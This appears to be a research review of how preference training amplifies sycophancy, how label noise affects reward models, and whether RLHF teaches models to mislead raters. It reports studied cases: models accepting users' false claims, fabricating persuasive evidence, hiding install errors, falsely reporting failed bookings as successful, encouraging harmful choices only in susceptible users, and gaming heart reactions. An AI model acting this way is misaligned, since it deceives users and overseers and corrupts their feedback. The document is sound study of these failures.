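Here β is the optimisation pressure, so a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the base policy. β had a different meaning in the over-optimisation formulas. Z is the average of exp(β × reward) across the base policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

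Suppose users say that antibiotics cure colds, and 62% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of about 0.5. If all answers that agree get one score and all answers that correct the user get another, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(0.5β), which is 1.6 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 4.

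| How often raters prefer the agreeing answer | Base answers that agree | After training at β = 1 | At β = 4 | At β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 20% | 29% | 65% | 93% |
| 62% | 1% | 2% | 7% | 36% |
| 56% | 20% | 24% | 40% | 63% |
| 38% | 20% | 13% | 3% | under 1% |

When β is 1, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees with a mistaken user by the raters' odds of preferring agreement, 62 to 38. When β is 4, it multiplies them by that ratio four times, so a model that agreed with one mistaken user in five now agrees with about two in three, although the raters' preferences are the same. The 56% in the third row is about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature of a response. In the last row, raters prefer corrections, and the same optimisation pressure reduces agreement.

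Shapira and colleagues prove a general version in which every response can have its own score. The change in how often a behaviour occurs equals the covariance, across the base policy's responses, between the behaviour and the weight exp(β × reward), divided by Z. The behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when responses that show it have a higher average weight than the rest. If each response either agrees or doesn't, this becomes

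change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of base answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers that do and don't. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 when p is 20% and only 0.01 when p is 1%, which is why a rare habit grows slowly at first. If the base policy never agrees with the mistake, training has nothing to reweight.

Best-of-n sampling works in a similar way. It multiplies a response's probability by n × U^(n−1), where U is the share of base responses that score no higher. With n = 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and one near the middle is almost never chosen. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring responses.

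### How the labels set the direction

To connect the reward gap to the raters, Shapira and colleagues next take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. A preference of 62% contributes about +0.5 and a preference of 38% about −0.5. Comparisons between two agreeing answers don't count, because they can't change one group's rewards relative to the other's.

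They then assume that the reward model was trained on unlimited data, can assign any score to any response, and is learning preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Under these assumptions, the average reward gap equals this bias statistic. Weak optimisation then makes the policy more sycophantic if the statistic is positive and less sycophantic if it is negative.

Real preferences won't fit the formula perfectly, so Shapira and colleagues also calculate how much misfit the result can tolerate. If the reward model's predicted probabilities are off by e on average, and all the probabilities lie between d and 1 − d, the reward gap is at least the bias statistic minus e / (d(1 − d)). With d = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22, so a bias statistic of 0.5 still guarantees a gap in favour of agreement. With an average error of 5 points, the term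 rises to 0.56, and the same statistic no longer guarantees such a gap.

The restriction to weak optimisation matters too, because strong optimisation depends on the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Agreeing answers then average 1 and corrections only 0.05. If 20% of base answers agree, that share rises to 27% at β = 0.5 but falls below 1% by β = 2, because stronger optimisation favours the rare corrections that score 5. Strong optimisation can also favour agreement when corrections have the higher average, if a few very flattering answers get extreme scores.

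Even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, very weak optimisation can make them less common. Suppose raters prefer 19 out of 20 agreeing answers 60% of the time, but the twentieth is so bad that they choose it only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 57% of the time overall, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.08, so very weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. Optimising at β = 0.1 is already enough to reverse this, because training soon discards the terrible answers and keeps the rest.

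Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the labels alone and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user who is wrong. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing this agreement, which is ln(m₁/m₀)/β. In the simple cold example, the penalty is 0.5, equal to the reward gap, and the model still agrees with one mistaken user in five, as it did before training. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know that the user is wrong. They did not test the remedy, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

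### Why random mistakes behave differently

Suppose raters really prefer response A with probability P, but a fraction ε of the labels get reversed at random. A label then favours A either because the rater preferred A and the label survived, or because the rater preferred B and it didn't:

P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

If a fraction ε of labels is reversed, the distance between a preference P and an even split shrinks from P − ½ to (1 − 2ε)(P − ½). The same response remains preferred as long as ε is below one half. With 20% of labels reversed, a 62% preference looks like 57% and the reward gap falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

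Random reversals weaken good and bad preferences alike. At β = 4, the smaller gap would raise agreement from 20% to 44% instead of 65%. But the developer needs more labels to tell which response raters prefer, roughly 2.8 times as many when 20% are reversed and 25 times as many when 40% are.

A developer who knows ε can also correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected contribution of reversed labels and divides by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.5 the divisor is zero and nothing can be learned. The correction does not remove a shared bias, which changes P itself and looks the same in the data as a real preference.

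### How much label noise training tolerates

Experiments mostly support this. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. They call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", which overstates the result for the model at 79%. Adding noise moved the predicted preferences towards 50–50, as the formula implies, but the models usually still picked the right response.

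Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, so it can hide this loss. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed up to half the labels in Anthropic-HH. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average reward gap halved when 16% were reversed for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. By the formula, a perfectly fitted model would lose half its gap at about 15% for a 95–5 preference and 25% for a mild one, so the small model's gap shrank roughly as expected and the larger model's shrank more slowly.

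Wu then used each reward model to select the best of up to 64 responses and evaluated the selections with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit shrank as the noise increased and disappeared when half the labels were reversed. Yet every reward model's own scores for its selections kept rising, even when the model was trained on pure noise.

That last model is also evidence that training can produce a preference the labels lack. Its scores rose with the length of the response, which raters can't have taught it, because reversing half the labels at random removes all information about their choices from the data. The correlation with length was 0.39, against 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels, though Wu seems to have used a different measure of correlation for each.

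In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's labels as correct, corrupted some of them and trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the result. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the drop was 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%.

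Labelling errors that follow a pattern can be far more damaging than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares randomly reversed labels in Anthropic-HH with labels reversed according to the length of the responses. The table gives the accuracy of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, where guessing would score 50%.

| Labels reversed | At random | According to length |
|---|---|---|
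| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of the labels by length did more harm than reversing 40% at random. The scores don't fall steadily, so chance probably moved some of them by a point or two. A more robust variant of DPO did well with 10% of the labels reversed by length, scoring 62.1%, but at 40% it scored 44.9%, which is worse than ordinary DPO and worse than guessing.

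Some systematic errors are less harmful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models' benchmark scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 with systematic calibration errors, compared with 0.84 with clean labels. This is presumably because the errors changed how strongly a response was preferred more than which response was preferred. Randomising a quarter of the labels lowered the score to 0.80.

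Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. By contrast, Gao, Alon and Metzler concentrated their noise on close pairs in one condition and found it no worse than uniform noise. The formula suggests that the results differ because Wu reversed every label on the chosen pairs, which makes ε equal to 1 there and reverses the preference. Averaging can't correct that, however low the error rate is across the whole dataset. Gao, Alon and Metzler's noisy labels still favoured the better response more often than not on every pair, however close, so no preference was reversed.

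Real labels probably fall somewhere between the two. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, but disagreement alone doesn't show whether most raters prefer the worse answer.

### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

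On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. This happened slightly more often with challenges than with suggestions, and about as often with the largest reward model as with the smallest. On the other 60–70%, the correcting responses scored higher, so according to the researchers' theory, weak optimisation would make a model less sycophantic on most of these questions.

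They next applied best-of-n to responses from a different model. Where the reward model had favoured agreement, a larger n made the selected response more likely to agree, and elsewhere it made agreement less likely. This result is nearly true by construction, since best-of-n selects whatever scores highest, but it does show that a bias measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. A published model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, but the researchers did not train it against the rewards they had measured.

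The 30–40% figure may not measure only a preference for agreement. The two sets of instructions also changed the style of the responses, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored an encouraging tone higher. They did not control for length, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models overvalue it. Some prompts also contained no mistake to correct. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer.

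Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with AI judges comes closer to showing amplification during training. For each of 20 values, they trained models using either a rubric that emphasised the value or one that emphasised its opposite, and tracked the gap between the models as training went on.

| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement under the emphasising rubric |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
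| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

By step 250 the difference had the expected sign for all 20 values. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the researchers had picked values likely to show it, and 20 others chosen at random gave effects in both directions. The experiment involved no human raters, so it shows what optimisation does with a biased reward but not where such a bias usually comes from.

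### Whether the root cause is in the labels

Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation can amplify a bias but can't create one, so the bias must come from the reward. They add that a reward learned from people's choices reflects those people, so its bias must come from them.

The second step depends on the assumption of unlimited data and capacity. A reward model with both would exactly reproduce any preferences that fit the formula, so the raters would be the only possible source of a tilt. Real reward models have neither, which Shapira and colleagues list among their study's limitations. Their experiments can't show whether the tilt in real reward models comes from the raters, because they measured only the reward models. They could have tested this by asking people to compare a sample of the same agreeing and correcting responses, then checking whether the reward models favoured agreement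 on the prompts where the people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models matched people on flattery, which fits the claim that the bias starts with raters, but differed from them on length, which does not fit it.

An example in the paper's appendix shows that fitting the reward can reverse a bias even with unlimited data. It has four responses, two that agree and two that correct. Raters prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, and no set of scores can reproduce these circular preferences. The bias statistic is +0.32, in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. If the groups swapped names, labels that leaned against agreement would produce a reward that favoured it. The preferences are contrived (raters choose d over c 94% of the time), and nobody has shown that real ones often behave this way. But raters who want different things can easily have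 circular preferences as a group, even when each rater is consistent.

The claim that optimisation can't create a bias also assumes that the policy's answers to one prompt can change without affecting its answers to any other. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one can change its answers to others. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 gave in to mistaken users far more often after DPO, although the comparisons contained no examples of this. Six other training methods that contrast chosen with rejected responses raised the rate at least as much. Training the model only to imitate the chosen responses raised it less than half as much.

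A defender of the theory could say that the bias was already in the labels and training only amplified it. The chosen responses came from a model that often gives in and the rejected ones from a model that seldom does, so the reward that best explains the labels favours whatever the first model would say, including on prompts outside the dataset. But no rater or judge had preferred agreement, and a developer who computed the bias statistic from the comparisons would have found no relevant pairs.

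### How much was there before

The size of the amplification depends heavily on the base policy, which in open models is often already very sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training.

| Sycophancy before → after preference training | SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) | Tülu 3 (8 billion) |
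|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 53% → 48% | 61% → 64% | 51% → 45% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 92% → 92% | 80% → 82% | 85% → 92% |
| Is too accommodating when giving personal advice | 77% → 74% | 84% → 88% | 75% → 74% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Percentages near 100 can understate a change. Tülu 3's rise from 85% to 92%, for example, doubles the odds of agreement. Even so, most of these models' sycophancy was present before any reward or preference label could have amplified it. Yang and colleagues point out that stronger models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human preferences may have had an earlier, indirect influence.

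OLMo 3's score for agreeing with opinions rose by another 11.7 points in the final stage, which Yang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. A reward for correct answers shouldn't favour agreement with a political opinion. If their description is complete, this fault also grew without biased preference labels, though they don't identify the cause.

Blank and colleagues found a much larger rise in how often models gave in at the same stage, which seems hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' figures for OLMo 3, but the two groups used different tests. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and challenges such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions, and their challenges escalated to written justifications and citations, which already made the model give in most of the time. How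 much preference training adds to this tendency evidently depends on the kind of pressure the user applies.

Yao and colleagues conclude that giving in to a simple objection can't be a habit amplified from pretrained models, because those models seldom do it. This conflicts less than it appears to with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which the base policy is the model just before training on the reward. By then, fine-tuning has usually introduced the habit.

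Their results fit less well with Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that a model confident in its knowledge, whatever the user believes, will be largely immune. After training, the models in Yao and colleagues' tests held their answers much more firmly. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, they switched to the wrong answer on 12–52% of questions they would otherwise have got right. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61–100%. Several models, including Llama 3.1, gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their weakest. A model can therefore be sure of a fact when the conversation begins and still produce many answers that agree with the user, which training can then amplify.

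### People who rate answers to their own questions

The theorems hold regardless of why raters favour agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, for example, use similar reasoning to argue that training could amplify the effects of strain on raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may also favour an agreeing answer because it seems kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief and so think the answer is correct.

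If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they are certain to hold the belief in question. A rater who knows that antibiotics don't treat colds would reject response B, but the person who asked for an antibiotic might well choose it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that models trained on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts will be more sycophantic than models trained on ratings by others.

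Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data offer some indirect support. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions, and they stood out for rewarding agreement with invalid moral claims. Their overall lean towards agreement rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did. Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, whom Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe as simulating users, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. People with a real problem may want agreement most when the matter is serious, while people playing a part may find it easier to prefer the careful answer.

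On the other hand, the crowdworkers leaned towards agreement slightly more than the Arena voters did across all claims, and the two groups saw different prompts and responses. A proper test would collect prompts from people who hold a mistaken belief, show the same pairs of answers to those people and to randomly chosen strangers, and train a separate model on each group's labels. It would also need some strangers who share the belief, to separate the effect of holding it from the effect of having written the prompt.

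## Whether training teaches models to mislead the raters

The formulas for how training amplifies a bias hold the raters' judgement fixed while the model changes, but how often raters make mistakes also depends on what they are reading. If training makes wrong answers harder to spot, the same raters will misjudge the new model's answers more often than the old one's, even with the same pay, time and guidelines. A developer that collects labels in several rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2, would then fit its next reward model to worse labels, and might conclude that its raters had become careless.

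If training teaches models to mislead raters, nobody could divide a model's faults neatly between raters and training. Raters miss some misleading answers, training makes such answers more common, and raters then miss more of them.

### The same raters before and after training

In the best-known test, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the answers of two small models before and after RLHF. One model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

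For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to check each answer against the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to test each program. Raters in both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of a model had produced an answer.

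The reading model went through RLHF twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments ("task-specific") and once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes ("general"). The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. These tests stood in for human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

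| Task | Raters' judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, yet raters approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They had not been much better than chance to begin with, because three minutes is very little time to check a claim against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The correct answers came from other people who had read the same passages without a time limit, so some of the raters' error was due to their working conditions.

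Carelessness doesn't explain the increase. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors when judging the trained model's output. Raters used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. In one programming case, the trained model's solution passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier version's passed 58.3%. The rater could see the mistake in the earlier program because its code was tidy. The later program was full of tangled loops, so the rater relied on running tests, and the program passed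 every test the rater ran.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the effect, which also requires a reward that wrong answers can receive.

The people who judged the answers had not labelled the data for the reward models, and nobody used their judgements for another round of training. The study therefore tests whether training makes mistakes harder to catch, but not whether the resulting bad labels make the next model worse.

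### The missing passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenged the reading results. They had planned to build on the study, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then found two problems in the original code.

The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so they couldn't check which answer was right. The code also cut each passage to 482 tokens before showing it to the policy during training. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The policy therefore usually lacked the information it needed to find the right answer, and about the only way left to raise its score was to argue more persuasively.

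Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but again left passages missing or shortened. All these runs used the general reward model.

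| Set-up | Accuracy before → after RLHF | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | about 52% → 50% | Yes |
| New model and prompts, passages missing or cut | stayed close to chance | No |
| New model and prompts, full passages | 49% → 72% | No |

The last two rows differ only in the passages, so the full text added roughly 20 points of accuracy. That is good evidence that the original policy failed to improve because it lacked information.

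The middle row, however, does not fit the critics' explanation. They write that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the simulation, yet the reward hacking disappeared while the information was still missing. The new model, the new prompts or chance must have removed it, and the critics did not have the computing budget to find out which. They argue that a result which vanishes after such modest changes was fragile anyway. That is a fair criticism, but it is separate from their claim about the missing information.

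Chandna and colleagues also used a narrower measure than the original study. They counted reward hacking only when accuracy fell as the reward rose, whereas Wen and colleagues tested whether people accepted more wrong answers. Nobody showed the new models' answers to human raters, so a model that is right 72% of the time could still be very persuasive when it is wrong.

If half of the original reading model's answers were wrong, raters using the general version went from accepting wrong answers in roughly 23% of all cases (half of 46.7%) to 35% (half of 70.2%). If the corrected model's mistakes were just as convincing, raters would accept a wrong answer in about 20% of cases (28% of 70.2%), fewer than before training, even though each mistake had become harder to catch.

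The critics did not rerun the programming task. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. However, the reward came from running the programs, so the missing text could not have corrupted it, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect. The rise in errors from 31.3% to 45.7% is therefore the result least weakened by the critique. But it comes from only ten raters and is barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.049). As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the human study for either task.

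The original authors stand by their claim, replying that they built flaws into the rewards to imitate weak supervision but never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They also say that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long document.

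The reply about raters is only partly convincing. A hurried rater can still look up one suspicious quotation, while this reward model could never catch an invented one. The authors cite earlier debate experiments in which the judges could not read the whole story either, but those judges had a tool that verified quotations. The paper also presents its method as a "standard RLHF pipeline", and few readers would take that to include a reward model that cannot see the text in question. (One of its appendices does list the reward model's inputs without a passage, so a careful reader might have guessed.)

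### Mistakes by engineers

Whoever is right about the intentions behind the study, the people who set up the training removed the passage, partly through a length limit in a configuration file. Their choices are a third source of faults, separate from the raters and optimisation. An experiment that only compares a model before and after RLHF will count the effects of those choices as effects of RLHF.

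Such mistakes can also be hard to notice from the usual measurements. In the original study, reward and human approval both rose during training, as a developer would hope. The warning sign was the model's lopsided choice of answer letters, which the study's authors had not known about. Even before RLHF, the model answered B 88.5% of the time.

The OLMo 3 developers' choice to pair a large model's answers with a tiny model's also looked sensible and had a side effect that nobody checked for. Both cases came to light because the researchers had published their code or data. Commercial developers rarely publish either, so outsiders can't tell how often their training has similar problems. Chandna and colleagues think a commercial team would treat the missing passage as a major bug, but the team would have to find it first.

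### Raters who see only part of the work

A reward model that isn't given the passage is an extreme case of a common problem, which is judging responses on incomplete information. When a model searches the web, runs programs or edits files, a rater often sees only the final report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse RLHF under these conditions in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assuming that raters form a belief about what happened from what they can see and prefer the response that seems better on average given that belief.

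In one example, an assistant tries to install some software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried it or hid a failed attempt.

As an invented example, suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and therefore values that log at −1.2 points.

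| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and lets errors show | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1.2 |

Training on these judgements teaches the assistant to hide its errors, even though the honest attempt is better. With these numbers, hiding errors looks better to the rater than showing them, unless the rater suspects that there is a hidden failure in more than five out of six logs that show no errors.

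The rater's 20% might have been accurate when training began. As the assistant learns to hide errors, more of the silent logs conceal failures and the estimate becomes inaccurate, so in this example training partly causes the rater's error. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would not be misled, but they consider that unrealistic.

They define two ways for a model to exploit a rater's limited view. In *deceptive inflation*, the model makes raters overestimate its work more than they otherwise would, and looks better as a result. In *overjustification*, it makes raters underestimate its work less, but does worse work to achieve this. For example, a sceptical rater might assume that a silent log means the assistant skipped a step, so the assistant learns to produce a long log that users don't want. This could be another way models learn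 to pad their output.

Their main theorem covers cases where the rater always sees the same thing when the same events occur. Suppose the policy that looks best to raters is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best to them. Then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these two behaviours relative to the best policy. Distrusting the model more does not necessarily help, since too little suspicion encourages it to hide errors and too much encourages it to show off.

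A developer could try to correct for what raters can't see. In four toy versions of these examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version given the raters' beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In practice, no developer knows its raters' beliefs exactly. Even perfect knowledge of them would sometimes not be enough to tell what raters want, because two different sets of values can produce identical judgements. The more direct remedy is to let raters see more, perhaps with an AI system helping them to check.

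The closest experiment with people since the Wen study tested shopping advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one chatbot on ratings given right after each conversation, when the customer could not yet know whether a product met their needs. They compared it with a second chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. In an online study, 200 participants each talked to one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and everyone rated the service again.

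| Chatbot trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

At first, people could not tell the worse adviser from the better one. In simulations, the first chatbot's ratings rose throughout training while its customers' outcomes got worse, and it learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. But a language model supplied the ratings used for training, and the participants never used the version of the chatbot from before training. The study therefore shows that people failed to notice bad advice, but only the simulations suggest that training made the advice worse.

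*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made assistants more prone to several kinds of disregard for the truth, notably paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. A rater who checks each sentence separately would miss paltering.

### Paid raters and users' reactions

Much of the argument about misleading models conflates two sources of feedback. Paid raters follow guidelines and usually judge other people's conversations, while users may press a thumbs-up button in the middle of a task. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions has led products to mislead people, and OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known example of how badly training on such signals can go wrong. They doubt only that the Wen study provides much evidence about ordinary training on paid raters' labels.

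There is a good reason to expect users to be easier to exploit. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model normally knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages reveal a lot about the person who will press the button. (Paid raters who write their own conversations, as Anthropic's early ones did, give away some of this too.)

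Williams and colleagues demonstrated the danger with simulated users. In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging it. The model learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A paid rater who sampled its conversations at random would see the bad behaviour in at most about one therapy conversation in 50, and the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

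Another setting matches the theory of limited views almost exactly. A chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking instead.

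Language models played all the users, with instructions about how to react. Williams and colleagues cited the Wen study to support their results, reasoning that if paid raters could be misled, users would be misled more easily. Carroll later helped write the critique of that study, so this part of the argument is now weaker than it was in 2024.

Meta has tested the idea on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a "Love" reaction (a heart). They added its score to helpfulness and safety rewards based on paid annotators' labels, and tried two weights for this score on live traffic.

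| Weight on the "Love" reward | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and at the higher weight it sometimes did so turn after turn, even though the user had given no sign of wanting to leave. Its tone also became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

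This is a clear case of a model gaming feedback from real people, but it isn't sophisticated deception, and Han and colleagues spotted it by reading the transcripts. Hearts are also a very weak signal. Users gave one to about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase is roughly 280 more hearts per million. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

In Meta's experiment, the evidence of a problem came from paid annotators' judgements, since the helpfulness score fell as the hearts increased. That score came from a reward model, which could have its own faults, but the two signals at least failed in different ways. A developer that relied on users' reactions alone would have seen only the 28% improvement.

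## Ways to get better labels and better raters

The paid annotators' labels that exposed the problem in Meta's experiment also contain errors. Researchers have tried repairing labels after collection, trusting some raters more than others, hiring experts, rewriting the task and giving raters an AI assistant. A remedy that removes random error can leave a bias that raters share in place or strengthen it. Most tests of these remedies measured overall quality rather than flattery or false confidence.

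### Repairing labels after collection

Automatic cleaning is inexpensive because it needs no new human work. Yeh and colleagues sorted the pairs in Anthropic-HH by how many of eight reward models supported the rater's choice, then used these groups to clean the dataset. They reversed the labels that all eight models opposed. In the harmlessness data, they deleted pairs whose labels had the support of only one to three models, because their re-examiners had often called both responses bad. They kept the rest, including most of the pairs that people disagreed about. By the proportions they report, this reverses about 7% of the labels and deletes about 8% of the pairs.

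They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the original data and on the cleaned version, HH-Clean. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, and the HH-Clean model won or tied 77% of the time. With three other training methods, it won or tied 71–73% of the time. Counting ties makes the improvement look larger than it is. Two identical models that tied on 40% of prompts would each win or tie 70% of the time.

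The HH-Clean model also correctly predicted 83% of the labels in its test set, compared with 72% for the original model. But each model was apparently tested on labels from its own version of the data. If the original model had predicted the opposite of every label that the cleaning reversed, correcting those test labels would have raised its score by about 7 points without any retraining.

This kind of cleaning can remove disagreement as well as errors. Most of the labels that both the models and the re-examiners contradicted were plain mistakes, but the method reverses every label that the models contradict, including those the re-examiners would have kept. Suppose a rater correctly rejects response B, the warm answer comparing antibiotics, but all eight reward models score it higher because of its tidy table. The cleaning would reverse the correct label. The evaluation might not reveal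 this, because the judges were GPT-4o and another reward model, which may favor the same features as the eight models. Yeh and colleagues also suggest a safer approach, asking raters to recheck any label that all the models contradict.

Another approach is to discard close comparisons. Most datasets have one label per pair, so a pair on which raters would split evenly looks like a clear win for one response. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that measuring such a split to within 10 percentage points would take 97 labels. They instead train a first reward model, measure the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and train again on the pairs with the largest gaps.

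GPT-4 judged how often the final models beat the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives the best result for each way of selecting the data.

| Model and training method | All data | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share of pairs kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
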